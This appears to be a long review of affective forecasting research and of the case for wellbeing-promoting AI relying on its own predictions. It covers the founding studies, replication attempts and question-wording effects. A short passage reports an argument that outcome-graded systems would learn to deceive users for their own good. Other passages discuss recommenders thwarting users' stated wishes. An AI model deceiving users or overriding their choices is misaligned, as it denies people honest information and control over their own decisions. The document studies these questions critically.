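# How well people predict their own wellbeing, and how far AI built to promote it can rely on their being wrong

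## What the claim says, how it is tested, and what designers infer from it

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. A student who books a beach holiday because she expects to enjoy it is making such a forecast, as is a lecturer who dreads losing his job because he expects to be miserable for years. Over the past three decades, psychologists and economists have compared people's forecasts with what they later report feeling. Many have concluded that people regularly mispredict their feelings, mostly by overestimating how much events will affect them. Researchers still disagree about how large the error is and how much of it comes from the way they ask their questions.

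The dispute now also matters to engineers, some of whom want recommender systems (the software that chooses which videos, products or places to show a person) and AI assistants to improve users' lives, not only win clicks or carry out requests. If people cannot tell what will make them happy, a system built to promote their wellbeing might have grounds to rely on its own prediction instead of theirs.

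### The standard test

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, followed 41 college students through a holiday. About two weeks before leaving, the students rated how strongly they expected to feel each of ten emotions, five pleasant and five unpleasant, and how much they expected to enjoy the trip. During the holiday a handheld computer beeped seven times a day, at random moments, and showed them the same questions in the present tense. A few days after coming home, and again about four weeks after the break, they rated the trip from memory. (Five more people dropped out of the analysis, one of whom had gone to London without his computer.)

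The students had expected to feel better on holiday than they reported feeling once they were there. They also overestimated how much irritation, worry and other negative emotion they would feel. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people picture the notable moments of a holiday and leave out the uneventful stretches.

In most studies that check forecasts, researchers collect a forecast, wait for the event, ask how the person feels, and calculate the difference. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example. Someone who forecasts 80 out of 100 for pleasant feeling and then reports 60 has overestimated by 20 points. This difference measures absolute accuracy, which is how close the forecast level is to the experienced level. But if this person's usual level is 50, the forecast correctly predicted that the day would be better than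 most. Psychologists call this relative accuracy, and they measure it by checking whether higher forecasts go with higher experiences across days, people or options.

A forecast also has several parts, which can go wrong separately. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, distinguish the valence of a feeling (good or bad), the specific emotion, its intensity and its duration. People seldom get the valence wrong, and they can usually predict the specific emotion, but not always. For example, women who imagined a job interviewer asking them sexually harassing questions predicted that they would be angry, while women who actually faced such questions mostly felt fear. The claim that people forecast badly is chiefly about intensity and duration.

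The spring-break study compared each student's forecast with the same student's later reports. Many other studies compare forecasters with different people who have had the experience. For example, one study in *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared the forecasts of people who had never been through a break-up with the happiness of people who had. With this design, researchers don't have to wait for a misfortune to happen, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Laboratory experiments can reduce this problem by assigning outcomes at random. Wilson and Gilbert describe a simulated dating game in which the experimenters randomly decided which students won a hypothetical date and which lost. Students who only imagined the outcome expected to feel happier after winning and unhappier after losing than the actual winners and losers reported.

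Even a well-run comparison of separate groups gives only an average error, and can't show whether the people who expected to suffer most were the ones who did. Following the same people from forecast to outcome can show this, but making a forecast may influence what they later report. Wirtz and colleagues found signs of this in students who took a trip. The students' expectations had some influence on how they remembered the trip, beyond what they had felt while travelling. This influence would make people look better at forecasting than they are.

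### Impact bias and its suspected causes

Wilson and Gilbert call the most common error the impact bias, meaning that people overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect their feelings. They had earlier called it the "durability bias", but came to think that name misleading because a study that measures feeling only once cannot separate strength from duration. College football fans, for example, expected to be happier the day after a win than they were. A single measurement that day cannot show whether they overestimated their joy at the final whistle or predicted it correctly but thought it would last longer.

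One suspected cause is focalism, which means thinking too much about the event in question and too little about everything else going on at the time. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe a fan who pictures the game but leaves out the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. When researchers had fans first think about what else they would be doing, the fans' forecasts became more moderate, which is decent evidence that focalism contributes to the error.

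Gilbert and colleagues proposed a further cause, immune neglect, that applies only to bad events. People defend themselves against unhappiness, for example by making excuses or deciding that an ex-partner was never really suitable, and these defences work best when people do not notice them. Immune neglect is the failure to foresee one's own ability to cope with and make sense of bad events. If it matters much, tests should find that forecasts of misery are further off than forecasts of joy.

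Adaptation is the fading of an event's effect on wellbeing as a person gets used to it. It produces a forecasting error only when people fail to expect it. Wilson and Gilbert argue that people adapt largely by explaining events to themselves. In their account, people attend to a surprising event, react to it, explain it, and then feel it less. In one experiment, students in a library unexpectedly received a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, they were in a better mood if the card's text made the gift hard to explain. Participants who only predicted their mood expected the opposite.

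### Three yardsticks

Researchers usually judge people's forecasts of their wellbeing against three measures. Momentary feeling is how people say they feel when a beep prompts them to report it. Remembered feeling is how they later say they felt during a period such as a day or a trip. Life satisfaction is their overall rating of their life, often on a scale from 0 to 10.

People's reports during an experience and their later memories of it can disagree badly. Before a three-week cycling tour of California, 5 percent of the riders expected to be disappointed. During the tour 61 percent said they were, but a week afterward only 11 percent remembered being disappointed, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The riders' forecasts were therefore far from what they reported during the tour but fairly close to what they remembered.

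Moeck and colleagues found something similar on ordinary days. Each evening for a week, 209 adults in Australia forecast their feelings for the next day. They then rated those feelings up to nine times during the day and once more at the end of it. Their forecasts of negative feeling were 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the average of the ratings made during the day, but did not differ detectably from the end-of-day ratings.

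Neither yardstick is simply the correct one. Momentary reports probably better reflect how the students felt during the holiday. But when Wirtz and colleagues asked them whether they would take the same trip again, only remembered feeling predicted their answers after the analysis accounted for the other measures. The study did not track whether they later did so. A system that learns from whether users say they would repeat an experience may therefore learn mostly how they remember it. Life satisfaction is even further from momentary feeling, since a parent may sleep badly and feel irritable for a year and still rate life a nine.

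Many forecasting studies have used a measure somewhere in between, asking people how happy they are "in general these days". This general question covers everything in a person's life, so the answer may differ from their answer to a specific question about how happy they are about a named event.

### The designer's argument

Clicks and ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but they are a poor guide to wellbeing. Denton, Davani and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google, point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that a flattering reply can comfort a user at once while weakening their capacity for self-reflection over time. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) urges caution about recommenders on similar grounds, because they tend to optimise for short-term reward. The natural remedy would be to ask users what they expect to be good for them, and the forecasting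 research bears on whether that would work. If those expectations are also a poor guide, asking may not help much, and the system might make the predictions itself.

*Aligning Daily Activities with Personality* (2019) presents an algorithm that predicts users' wellbeing from how well their activities fit their personality traits. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) argues that choices, preferences and wellbeing do not always match, and that AI able to predict emotional responses could improve measures of wellbeing.

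The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, offer a compact way to see what such a system takes for granted. Let *D(X)* be the choice a person actually makes, where *X* stands for tastes and circumstances, and let *D\*(X)* be the choice the same person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. The mistake is then

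*ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)*.

Someone who wants to leave people alone assumes that *ε* is close to zero. Someone who nudges them, say by enrolling every employee in a pension plan unless they opt out, assumes that people err in the same direction, at least on average. An ordinary recommender offers what similar people chose, which relies on their errors cancelling out. A wellbeing-promoting system that corrects its users one by one needs information about how each user errs in each case, which is more than any of these approaches requires. It may also aim for what would make the person happiest instead of *D\**, which is what the person would choose on reflection. These can differ, for example when someone chooses to give up a pleasant year to care for a dying parent.

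Written out in full, the argument for letting the system's prediction prevail has five premises:

1. People's forecasts miss their later experience by more than a fault of measurement.
2. The system's designers know the direction of the error in advance for the case at hand.
3. The error changes which option is best for the user, or whether an option is worth its cost.
4. The system predicts this user's wellbeing better than the user does.
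5. The system may act on its prediction against the user's.

Each premise calls for a different kind of evidence, and a great deal of support for one may do nothing for the next.

Testing whether forecasts really miss takes replications and close attention to wording. *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that people forecast the intensity of their feelings about an event more accurately than they forecast how they will feel in general. If most of the gap between forecast and experience comes from asking general questions, designers have little to correct. But wording does not easily explain the result of one version of the dating game, in which participants could choose a dose of a supposedly mood-lifting herbal drug. Those who imagined losing chose a larger dose than those who had actually lost.

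Designers need evidence about the particular kind of forecast to know whether people will overestimate or underestimate their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert note exceptions to the impact bias. For example, shoppers who have just eaten their fill underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. Moeck and colleagues found that people slightly overestimated their good feelings when they forecast a whole day. In a second study, participants forecast the event they were least looking forward to that day. They underestimated their good feelings by 0.15 of a point on a five-point scale and overestimated their bad feelings by about as much. A system that lowered every forecast slightly would have made the second study's forecasts of good feeling less accurate.

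A forecasting error can be large and predictable without changing the decision. Suppose a buyer expects 80 points of happiness from one new car and 70 from another, while her old car gives her 55. If both new cars deliver 15 points less than she expects, she gets 65 or 55, and she has still picked the better of the two. But her gain over keeping the old car falls from 25 points to 10, which may no longer justify the loan. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes making this comparison by checking whether a recommendation leaves the user better off than the next-best alternative. In the library coin experiment, by contrast, forecasters got the order of the options backwards. Designers can tell whether errors change the order only from studies that compare options.

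Evidence that people mispredict their own wellbeing does not establish that the system predicts it better. Ludwig and colleagues write that people are "notoriously bad at forecasting", but the errors they list are mostly about how long projects take, how often rare events happen and how well job candidates will perform. Only one concerns the forecaster's own future tastes (people are too ready to buy convertibles on hot days). Their leading example of a superior algorithm is one that predicts whether defendants will skip court or be re-arrested. Those outcomes can be checked against records, unlike how much a user enjoyed an evening. *Aligning Daily Activities with Personality* concedes that large datasets matching people's activities to their reported wellbeing are hard to collect, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* adds that most existing measures rely on correlates of wellbeing,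 with little understanding of its causes. Users also have private information, as Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge. To show that the system predicts better, researchers would need to have it and the user forecast the same experience, then check both forecasts against the same measure.

Whether a system may act against its user's prediction is an ethical question that no experiment can answer. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) pose a hard case in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. A recommender infers that someone has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos are bad for such people, but this person wants to see them. The question is whether the system may, or even must, thwart that wish. Ludwig and colleagues prefer algorithms that serve as "thought partners" and leave the decision with the person. In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2025)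 likewise favours AI "choice engines" that help consumers overcome their biases while preserving a high degree of freedom of choice. He had already warned in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) that self-interested actors might use such tools to exploit the same biases.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that a system graded only on outcomes would learn to deceive users for their own good. For example, inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it. They would therefore make honesty a fixed limit that no gain in wellbeing can override. Under that limit, a system that expects a holiday to disappoint a user could choose how to tell them, but could not invent a storm to put them off going.

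## The founding studies and the attempts to repeat them

The designer's argument starts from the premise that people mispredict how they will feel. Much of the support for this premise goes back to two papers in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Gilbert and colleagues reported six studies in 1998, and Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues published *Focalism*, which includes studies of college football fans, in 2000. Both papers are more than 25 years old, so other researchers have had plenty of time to repeat the studies.

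### Break-ups, tenure and an election

Gilbert and colleagues first surveyed 571 psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin, 532 of whom gave complete answers. Everyone rated their general happiness on a scale from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through a break-up also predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and their predictions averaged 3.89. The 36 students who had been through a break-up in the past two months were much happier than that, averaging 5.42, which was slightly above the 5.27 average for students who had never had one.

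The questionnaire also covered new relationships. The 334 single students predicted an average score of 5.79 six months into a new relationship, and students who had been in one for six months or less averaged 5.91. Students' predictions were therefore roughly accurate for new relationships, though far too gloomy for break-ups.

Gilbert and colleagues point out that comparing separate groups could be misleading here. Students who cope badly with rejection may cling to their partners, in which case the group with no break-ups would contain the people a break-up would hurt most. Some of the students who had broken up had presumably ended the relationship themselves and were glad of it.

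Almost nobody wants to be denied tenure (a permanent university post), so the researchers studied that next. They wrote to current and former assistant professors at the same university. Of those who replied, 33 had not yet faced the decision, 47 had won tenure and 20 had been denied it. Those still waiting predicted that their happiness would average 5.90 in the first five years after winning tenure and 3.42 in the first five years after being denied it. Among professors who had faced the decision in the past five years, those who won tenure reported 5.24 and those who were denied it reported 4.71. For years six to ten, the forecasts were close to the reports, at 5.65 against 5.82 after a success and 4.97 against 5.23 after a failure. The forecasters expected to recover from a failure, but more slowly than the unsuccessful professors seem to have done.

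Only seven professors had missed out on tenure in the past five years, and their answers varied a lot. Taken alone, these answers are compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2.9 to 6.5, which includes the forecast.

The election study followed the same people from forecast to outcome. In 1994 an experimenter stopped 57 voters as they left a campus polling station, and asked how happy they would be a month later if their candidate for governor won or lost. George Bush beat Ann Richards. A month later the researchers managed to reach only 25 of the 57 by telephone. Richards voters had expected their happiness to drop from 5.00 to 4.07, but it was 5.33. Bush voters had predicted 4.90 and reported 4.40, a gap too small to be statistically significant in such a small group. (The paper's text counts ten Richards voters and fifteen Bush voters, while its table has these numbers the other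 way round. The table must be right, because whole-number ratings from ten people cannot average 4.07.)

Richards voters' opinion of Bush also improved. Before the election they rated him 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor, and they expected to give him the same rating if he won. A month after his victory, before he had taken office, they gave him 3.60. The shift is small, but it fits the idea that people come to accept bad outcomes without expecting to.

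Gilbert and colleagues then pooled the three studies and expressed the error as a correlation, where zero means no gap between forecast and experience. The correlation was about 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good events. Immune neglect predicts this asymmetry, but Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge a more mundane explanation, that losing a partner or a job may be a bigger event than gaining one.

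### Three bad events in the laboratory

To test immune neglect more directly, the researchers staged three bad events, each in two versions, one easy to explain away and one hard. People who foresee their own coping should expect to feel worse in the hard version, while people who neglect it should expect to feel equally bad in both.

In one experiment, 73 students learned, or imagined learning, that they had the dullest of three personality types. Some heard that the classification came from a computer program, a source that is fairly easy to dismiss. Others heard that two experienced clinicians had agreed on it. Five minutes later, students with a high opinion of themselves were happier if the news came from the computer (5.31 on a seven-point scale) than if it came from the clinicians (3.80). Similar students who only predicted their feelings did not expect to be happier if the news came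 from the computer.

But the crucial groups were tiny. Only five self-confident students heard from the clinicians, and only five predicted their reaction to the computer. The five who heard from the clinicians were, if anything, less happy than forecasters expected. Less self-confident students predicted their feelings almost exactly. Students therefore clearly overestimated their misery in only one of the experiment's four comparisons.

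The next study used a newspaper story about a baby who suffocates when his playpen collapses. The participants were 143 women at the University of Virginia (men had barely reacted to the story in a pilot test). Twenty-nine read the story, and 114 read a summary and predicted how the full version would make them feel. The forecasters expected their fear and worry to rise by 2.21 points on a nine-point scale if the parents and babysitter were to blame for the death, and by 2.42 points if they were not. Among the women who read the story, fear and worry rose by 0.12 and 1.34 points, respectively.

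Gilbert and colleagues think readers comforted themselves by blaming the adults. But the two versions differed in other ways. The baby with careless carers was severely brain-damaged, had only two or three years to live, and came from a poor family who lived in a trailer. The other baby was healthy and his parents were well off. These differences may have made the first baby's death less upsetting to some readers.

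The job-rejection study is the best designed of the six. It followed the same people, gave them all the same bad news and tested whether making a forecast changed how they felt. Ninety-one women at the University of Texas interviewed for a job that paid $25 for trying out products. Some were told that one business student would decide, based on questions with little bearing on the job. Others were told that three business students would hear answers to relevant questions and could reject a candidate only if all three agreed. Every woman then received a rejection letter. The researchers dropped 13 women, nearly all for suspecting a trick, leaving 78.

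Half of the remaining women had made forecasts. They expected their happiness to fall by about two points on a ten-point scale, whether the decision procedure was fair or unfair, and they expected to feel much the same ten minutes later. Straight after they read the letter, their happiness had fallen by 0.68 points under the fair procedure and 0.40 under the unfair one. Ten minutes later, it was 1.26 points below its starting level under the fair procedure and back to its starting level under the unfair one. The 39 women who had made no forecasts reported similar feelings, so forecasting does not seem to have changed how the women felt.

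This is good evidence that the women overestimated how bad a rejection would feel. The evidence that immune neglect was the reason is weaker. The crucial test is whether the version of the event affected experiences more than forecasts. In the playpen and job studies, this test gave p-values of 0.25 and 0.18. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) In the feedback experiment, the test succeeded only among the self-confident students. Gilbert and colleagues relied on narrower comparisons, such as whether women felt better ten minutes after an unfair rejection than after a fair one. That comparison was significant, but those in the feedback and playpen studies were borderline, at 0.054 and 0.05.

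### An odd figure for the break-up study

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) later pooled forecasting studies from many teams in a meta-analysis, *Accuracy and Artifact*. They converted each result into Hedges's *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They coded five of the 1998 studies at values from 0.46 (the personality feedback) to 1.06 (the job rejection). They coded the break-up study at −0.10, which would mean that students slightly underestimated their feelings.

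This seems to have happened because the coded figure covers only the new relationships and leaves out the break-ups. In the published averages, single students forecast 5.79 and students in new relationships reported 5.91, which gives a *g* of −0.10. The break-up forecast was 3.89 and students who had recently broken up reported 5.42, which gives about 1.0. The figures for tenure (0.69) and the election (0.67) match an average of the good and bad outcomes, and the same averaging would have given the break-up study about 0.46.

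In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) accuse Levine and colleagues of miscoding some studies, and this entry may be another example. It hardly affects the overall average, which draws on 156 effects, but the −0.10 is not reliable evidence that students can forecast how they will feel after a break-up.

### Football fans and the diary exercise

The football fans overestimated how much their team's win or loss would affect their happiness. Levine and colleagues list two figures for these studies, 0.71 and 1.10. The forecasts and experiences behind the 0.71 figure came from separate studies.

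Some fans made more moderate forecasts after filling in a long diary about what else they would be doing after the game. *Accuracy and Artifact* recounts that this reduced their overestimate but did not eliminate it. The fans also overestimated how much they would think about the game, which helps explain their mistaken forecasts.

The diary result is more informative than another demonstration that forecasts are too high, because the researchers changed one thing and the forecasts moved. One weakness is that these fans' forecasts were too high to begin with, so anything that lowered them would have made them look more accurate. The evidence about how much the fans expected to think about the game is therefore important, because it ties the error to focalism in particular.

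### The search for direct replications

A direct replication repeats the original procedure with new people, which makes it better at showing whether the original result was a fluke. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different event or method, such as an exam instead of a football match, and is better at showing how widely the result applies. The most convincing direct replications are also preregistered, meaning the researchers publish their plan before collecting data and so cannot pick whichever analysis gives the result they want.

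The FLoRA Replication Atlas is a database run by the open-science network FORRT. According to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, it pairs more than 4,400 original findings with the results of later attempts to repeat them. Searches by title turn up no entry for either the 1998 or the 2000 paper, and no preregistered direct replications were found for any of their studies. FORRT warns in *Studies with no replication on record* that a missing record is not evidence of failure, and some attempts may never have reached the atlas.

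Still, it would be unwise to assume that attempts to repeat the studies would succeed, because publication in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* did not guarantee that a finding could be repeated. FORRT's page for the journal lists 32 papers from 2008 that other researchers later tried to repeat, and only nine have even one successful attempt on record. Those papers cover many unrelated topics, and researchers may be keener to repeat findings they doubt, so the figure is weak evidence about affective forecasting in particular.

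The closest thing to a direct replication came from the critics. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, ran a study similar to the one about the baby's death, with 365 participants. A group of 94 read a summary and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, and their forecasts averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Three other groups read the article and reported their feelings at different moments:

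| When readers reported their feelings | Number of readers | Average bad feeling | Overestimate (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 93 | 4.33 | 0.29 |
| After the two filler questions from 1998 | 92 | 3.41 | 0.74 |
| After a neutral two-minute video | 86 | 2.93 | 1.06 |

With the original filler questions, which asked how well written the story was and how far it had held the reader's attention, the overestimate returned and was sizeable. This strongly supports the 1998 result, because the researchers who reproduced it were arguing that such results are partly a product of procedure. It also shows how easily the size of the error changes, since two innocuous questions more than doubled it.

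Levine and colleagues report no significant bias among people who answered immediately (*p* = 0.16). That *p*-value is corrected for multiple comparisons. Without the correction it would be about 0.04, so a small overestimate straight after reading remains quite possible. Their reply includes no comparison between blameworthy and blameless carers, so the part of the original study that bears on immune neglect remains untested. They also do not describe the study as preregistered.

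The diary exercise has also been partly repeated, in a study by Levine and Kaplan that *Accuracy and Artifact* describes. Their study closely followed a later experiment in the football paper. They asked people to imagine an accident at a space station that killed several astronauts. People who first completed diary questionnaires about a typical day made less extreme forecasts of how happy they would be two days after the accident. Because the accident was imaginary, the study could not test whether the exercise made forecasts more accurate.

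### Similar results with other events

Conceptual replications are much easier to find. *Affective forecasting* (Happier Lives Institute, 2022) lists overestimates among sports fans, students waiting for exam results, people going through break-ups and people learning the result of an HIV test. It also describes a study of kidney patients who expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher (out of 100) a year after a transplant, but reported an improvement of 15 points after the operation.

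Some of this work fixes weaknesses in the founding studies. In the break-up research on the institute's list, Eastwick and colleagues (2008) compared what people expected to feel before a break-up with what the same people felt after it. The result therefore can't be explained by students who had never had a break-up being a different sort of person. The election result has also reappeared in a larger sample. Before the 2008 US presidential election, Levine and colleagues collected forecasts from 394 students who clearly preferred one candidate. The students overestimated how strongly Barack Obama's victory would affect them, but only when the researchers later asked about their happiness in general. This too is a conceptual replication, because the students reported their feelings within three days of the election, while the Texas voters reported theirs after a month.

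Chance alone probably did not produce all of these results, since a fluke in one laboratory would be unlikely to recur among football fans, voters and kidney patients. But the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies.

One reason is that many of the studies share a method. They ask the general question about happiness, then repeat it after the event without mentioning the event. If that procedure exaggerates the error, every study that uses it will exaggerate it, and agreement between them won't show that their estimates are accurate.

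The researchers overlap as well. Gilbert or Wilson wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 44 sources in the 2012 meta-analysis, and Elizabeth Dunn, who has published with both, wrote or co-wrote three more. Another four come from van Dijk, Finkenauer and Pollmann in various combinations, and three from Hoerger and co-workers. So half of the sources come from three groups of collaborators. It is normal for researchers to follow up their own ideas, but people who work together tend to share questionnaires, assumptions and habits of analysis, so their results are not fully independent.

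Small samples are a further problem. Five of the six 1998 studies took place at one university, and more than half of all the participants were in the break-up study. The tenure result depends on seven people and the feedback result on groups of five. Small studies often greatly overestimate or underestimate an effect. If journals prefer clear results, they are more likely to publish the overestimates, and the published average will be too high. Levine and colleagues' statistical checks found little sign of this bias, but such checks cannot rule it out.

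Failed conceptual replications are also easier to excuse. If people forecast their feelings about an exam correctly, a researcher can reasonably say that the exam was not important enough to test the theory, but a successful exam study would probably have counted as support. Direct replications are harder to dismiss this way, because the original researchers have already accepted the procedure as a fair test.

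### Two loose uses of "replicated"

Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) write in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* that the impact bias "has been replicated in both field and laboratory studies". They mean that researchers have found it with many different events, such as lost jobs, lost elections and failed exams. That is true of conceptual replications, but readers could easily take it to mean that other teams have rerun the original experiments.

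A more recent example looks stronger because it is an actual replication. In 2025, Chin and Feldman repeated a 2007 study by Van Boven and Ashworth of the emotions people feel when thinking about past and future events. FORRT's *Looking forward, looking back* records the outcome as mixed, with success for menstruation but only partial success for Thanksgiving Day and a vacation.

Van Boven and Ashworth, however, asked whether looking forward to an event produces more emotion than looking back on it. Someone may feel more excited about next month's holiday than about last month's and still accurately predict how much fun the next one will be. Levine and colleagues left the 2007 paper out of their meta-analysis because it did not report both forecast and experienced emotion. Chin and Feldman's results, successful or not, are therefore not evidence for or against the impact bias.

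### A verdict on each study

The searches found no full direct replication of any founding study. In the table, "never directly tested" means that they found no direct replication.

| Founding study | Whose forecasts and experiences | Closest later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ups (1998) | Different groups | Eastwick and colleagues compared expectations before a break-up with feelings after it | Never directly tested |
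| Tenure (1998) | Different groups | None found for tenure decisions | Never directly tested |
| Election (1998) | Same people | Levine and colleagues found an overestimate in the 2008 presidential election | Never directly tested |
| Personality feedback (1998) | Different groups, assigned at random | None found with the same feedback | Never directly tested |
| Story of a child's death (1998) | Different groups | Levine and colleagues found the overestimate again but reported no test of blame | Partly repeated |
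| Job rejection (1998) | Same people, plus a group that made no forecasts | None found with the same procedure | Never directly tested |
| Football games (2000) | Partly from separate studies | Other studies of sports fans found overestimates | Never directly tested |
| Diary exercise (2000) | Fans with and without the exercise | Levine and Kaplan found milder forecasts for an imagined accident | Partly repeated |

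The job-rejection study would be the most useful one to repeat, and it would not be expensive. Ten minutes after the letter, the women who had made forecasts felt about 0.8 standard deviations worse after a fair rejection than after an unfair one. If the true difference is half as large, a new study would need roughly 100 people in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, compared with the 20 or so that Gilbert and colleagues had.

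## Does the wording of the question create the error?

Most of the studies that made the impact bias famous asked people how happy they would be "in general". Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that this wording creates part of the error. If they are right, people know more about their future feelings than those studies suggest. The designer would also need better evidence for the first premise, that faulty measurement doesn't account for all of the error in people's forecasts.

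### One question, two meanings

In the usual procedure, a researcher asks a voter to imagine that her candidate has lost, and then asks, "In general, how happy will you feel?" A few days after the election, the researcher asks how happy she feels in general, without mentioning the result. The wording hardly changes, but people interpret a question in light of what came just before it. Because the voter has just imagined a defeat, she may well assume that the first question is about how she will feel about it. When she answers the second, nobody has mentioned the defeat, and she thinks about her week as a whole. Her forecast then looks wrong even if she predicted her disappointment perfectly.

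People's feelings about an event can differ greatly from their overall mood. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries for several days a few months before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again a few months after. Their everyday emotions were much the same in both periods, but when the researchers asked about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

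Misreading the question is different from focalism, although both make forecasts too extreme. In focalism, the voter understands that the question is about her overall mood but answers wrongly because she expects the election to occupy her thoughts more than it will. If she misreads the question, she answers a different one, perhaps correctly. The distinction matters to a designer because better wording would remove a misreading but might not reduce focalism. A system could also repeat the researchers' mistake by asking a user how much she would enjoy a concert and then checking her answer against her average mood that week. It would wrongly conclude that she was bad at predicting how much she enjoys concerts.

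Wilson and his co-workers had anticipated the objection in their 2000 football paper. They replied that focalism predicts the supposed misreading, since people who overestimate how much they will think about an event will naturally take the question to be about that event. Settling this requires experiments that change the wording while holding the event constant.

### Obama's victory

In their study of the 2008 election, Levine and colleagues surveyed 394 students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, three weeks before the vote and again just after it, and randomly varied the wording of the question each time. Before the vote, half the students forecast their happiness in general and half forecast their happiness about the result. After it, the researchers randomly split each group again between the general and the specific question.

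The wording of the forecasting question made almost no difference. Obama supporters imagining his victory predicted 7.43 on a nine-point scale when asked how they would feel in general, and 7.50 when asked how they would feel about the result. McCain supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06 for the same outcome.

The error depended heavily on the wording of the later question. Among students asked how happy they were in general, Obama supporters had overestimated their happiness (*g* = 0.48), and McCain supporters had overestimated their unhappiness (*g* = 1.44). Among those asked how happy they were about the election result, Obama supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted (*g* = 0.17), and McCain supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted (*g* = 0.05).

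Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the students could predict, on average, how they would feel about the result. But it does not show that they misread the general question, because students who understood it but expected to think about little except the election would also have given the same forecast under both wordings.

Levine and colleagues also report that forecasts and later feelings correlated at 0.89 with the specific question and only 0.30 with the general one. The higher figure overstates how well students predicted their feelings, because it pools supporters of rival candidates. Obama's supporters expected to be happy about his victory and were, while McCain's expected to be unhappy and were, so anyone who knew only which side a student was on could have predicted much of the variation. Even if students had no idea how they would compare with others on their own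 side, the correlation would be around 0.55, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads that assumes reports varied within each camp about as much as forecasts did. By the same calculation, 0.89 implies a correlation of perhaps 0.7 within each camp, which would still be good.

### Asking people what they thought the question meant

To find out whether students misread the general question, the researchers asked another 200 students to imagine that their candidate had won the 2012 election. After making a forecast, each student saw the question again and chose between two interpretations of it, then between two more with different wording. Of those who had answered the general question, 75 percent chose the election-specific meaning from the first pair and 81 percent from the second. Those who chose it from the first pair also predicted more happiness than those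 who chose the general meaning (7.74 against 7.04).

These percentages are probably less precise than they look. Students chose an interpretation only after answering, so some may have inferred from their answer how they must have read the question. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the election-specific options shared more words with the question, which may have made them more tempting. But they point out that students made their forecasts before seeing the options, so the options' wording could not have affected the forecasts.

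### Two extra questions before an exam

The exam study tested whether clearer wording could reduce the error. Two weeks before a psychology midterm, 181 students predicted how happy they would feel in general during the week after getting their grades, if the grade was lower than they expected, as expected or higher. For each outcome, half of them first predicted how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Because these students had just described their feelings about the grade, they had little reason to mistake the question about general happiness for another question about the grade.

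Most students did worse than they had expected. Sixty percent had predicted a grade in the A range, and 18 percent got one. Among the students who did worse, those who had answered only the usual question predicted a happiness of 4.42 and reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Those who had answered the two short extra questions predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63. The extra questions cut the error by two thirds, though the remaining error was still statistically significant.

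The results for good news are much less certain. Among students who had answered the extra questions, Levine and colleagues found no significant overestimate in either the ten who got the grade they expected or the nine who got a better one. Those nine had predicted 6.78 and reported 5.44, a gap twice as large as the one among the disappointed students. With so few people, the gap could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that they predicted accurately.

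When students predicted and reported their feelings about the grade itself, the averages matched closely. The disappointed students, for example, predicted 4.34 and reported 4.04. But the correlation between forecast and report was only 0.31, compared with 0.89 in the election study. The researchers suggest that "lower than expected" covered everything from a slightly worse grade to a fail, so students could not know how large a disappointment they were forecasting.

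A companion study of 163 students tested whether the extra questions worked by preventing a misreading. On one pair of interpretations, the share of students who took the general question to be about the grade was 63 percent without the extra questions and 39 percent with them. On the other pair, it was 57 percent without them and 32 percent with them. Students who had answered the extra questions also expected to be much happier after a poor grade than the other students did (4.94 versus 3.48).

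But the analysis connecting these two results considerably weakens the simplest version of the objection. By its measure, the change in how students read the question explains only 0.14 of a point, about a tenth of the almost 1.5-point improvement. The true share may be larger, because choosing between two set phrases is a crude measure of what someone understood. Even so, the extra questions probably had another effect. Asking students whether a grade will affect their overall mood may prompt them to think that it might not affect it much.

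The astronaut study, in which people imagined a fatal accident at a space station, separated the two causes more directly. Participants reported how often they expected to think about the accident and how they had understood the question. Each answer was associated with how extreme their forecasts were, even with the other held constant, as one would expect if focalism and misreading both contribute. But the diary exercise, which Wilson's team had designed to reduce focalism, also raised the share of people who read the question correctly from 56 to 68 percent, so the two causes are hard to separate in practice.

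### The average of 84 studies

Levine and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in other people's research, in a meta-analysis of 84 studies published by the end of 2010, with 9,870 participants. Overall, people overestimated their feelings by a *g* of 0.55. They sorted the studies by whether the question about experience mentioned the event and whether it was asked immediately after the event. They counted any pause as a delay, even a few minutes or a couple of unrelated questions.

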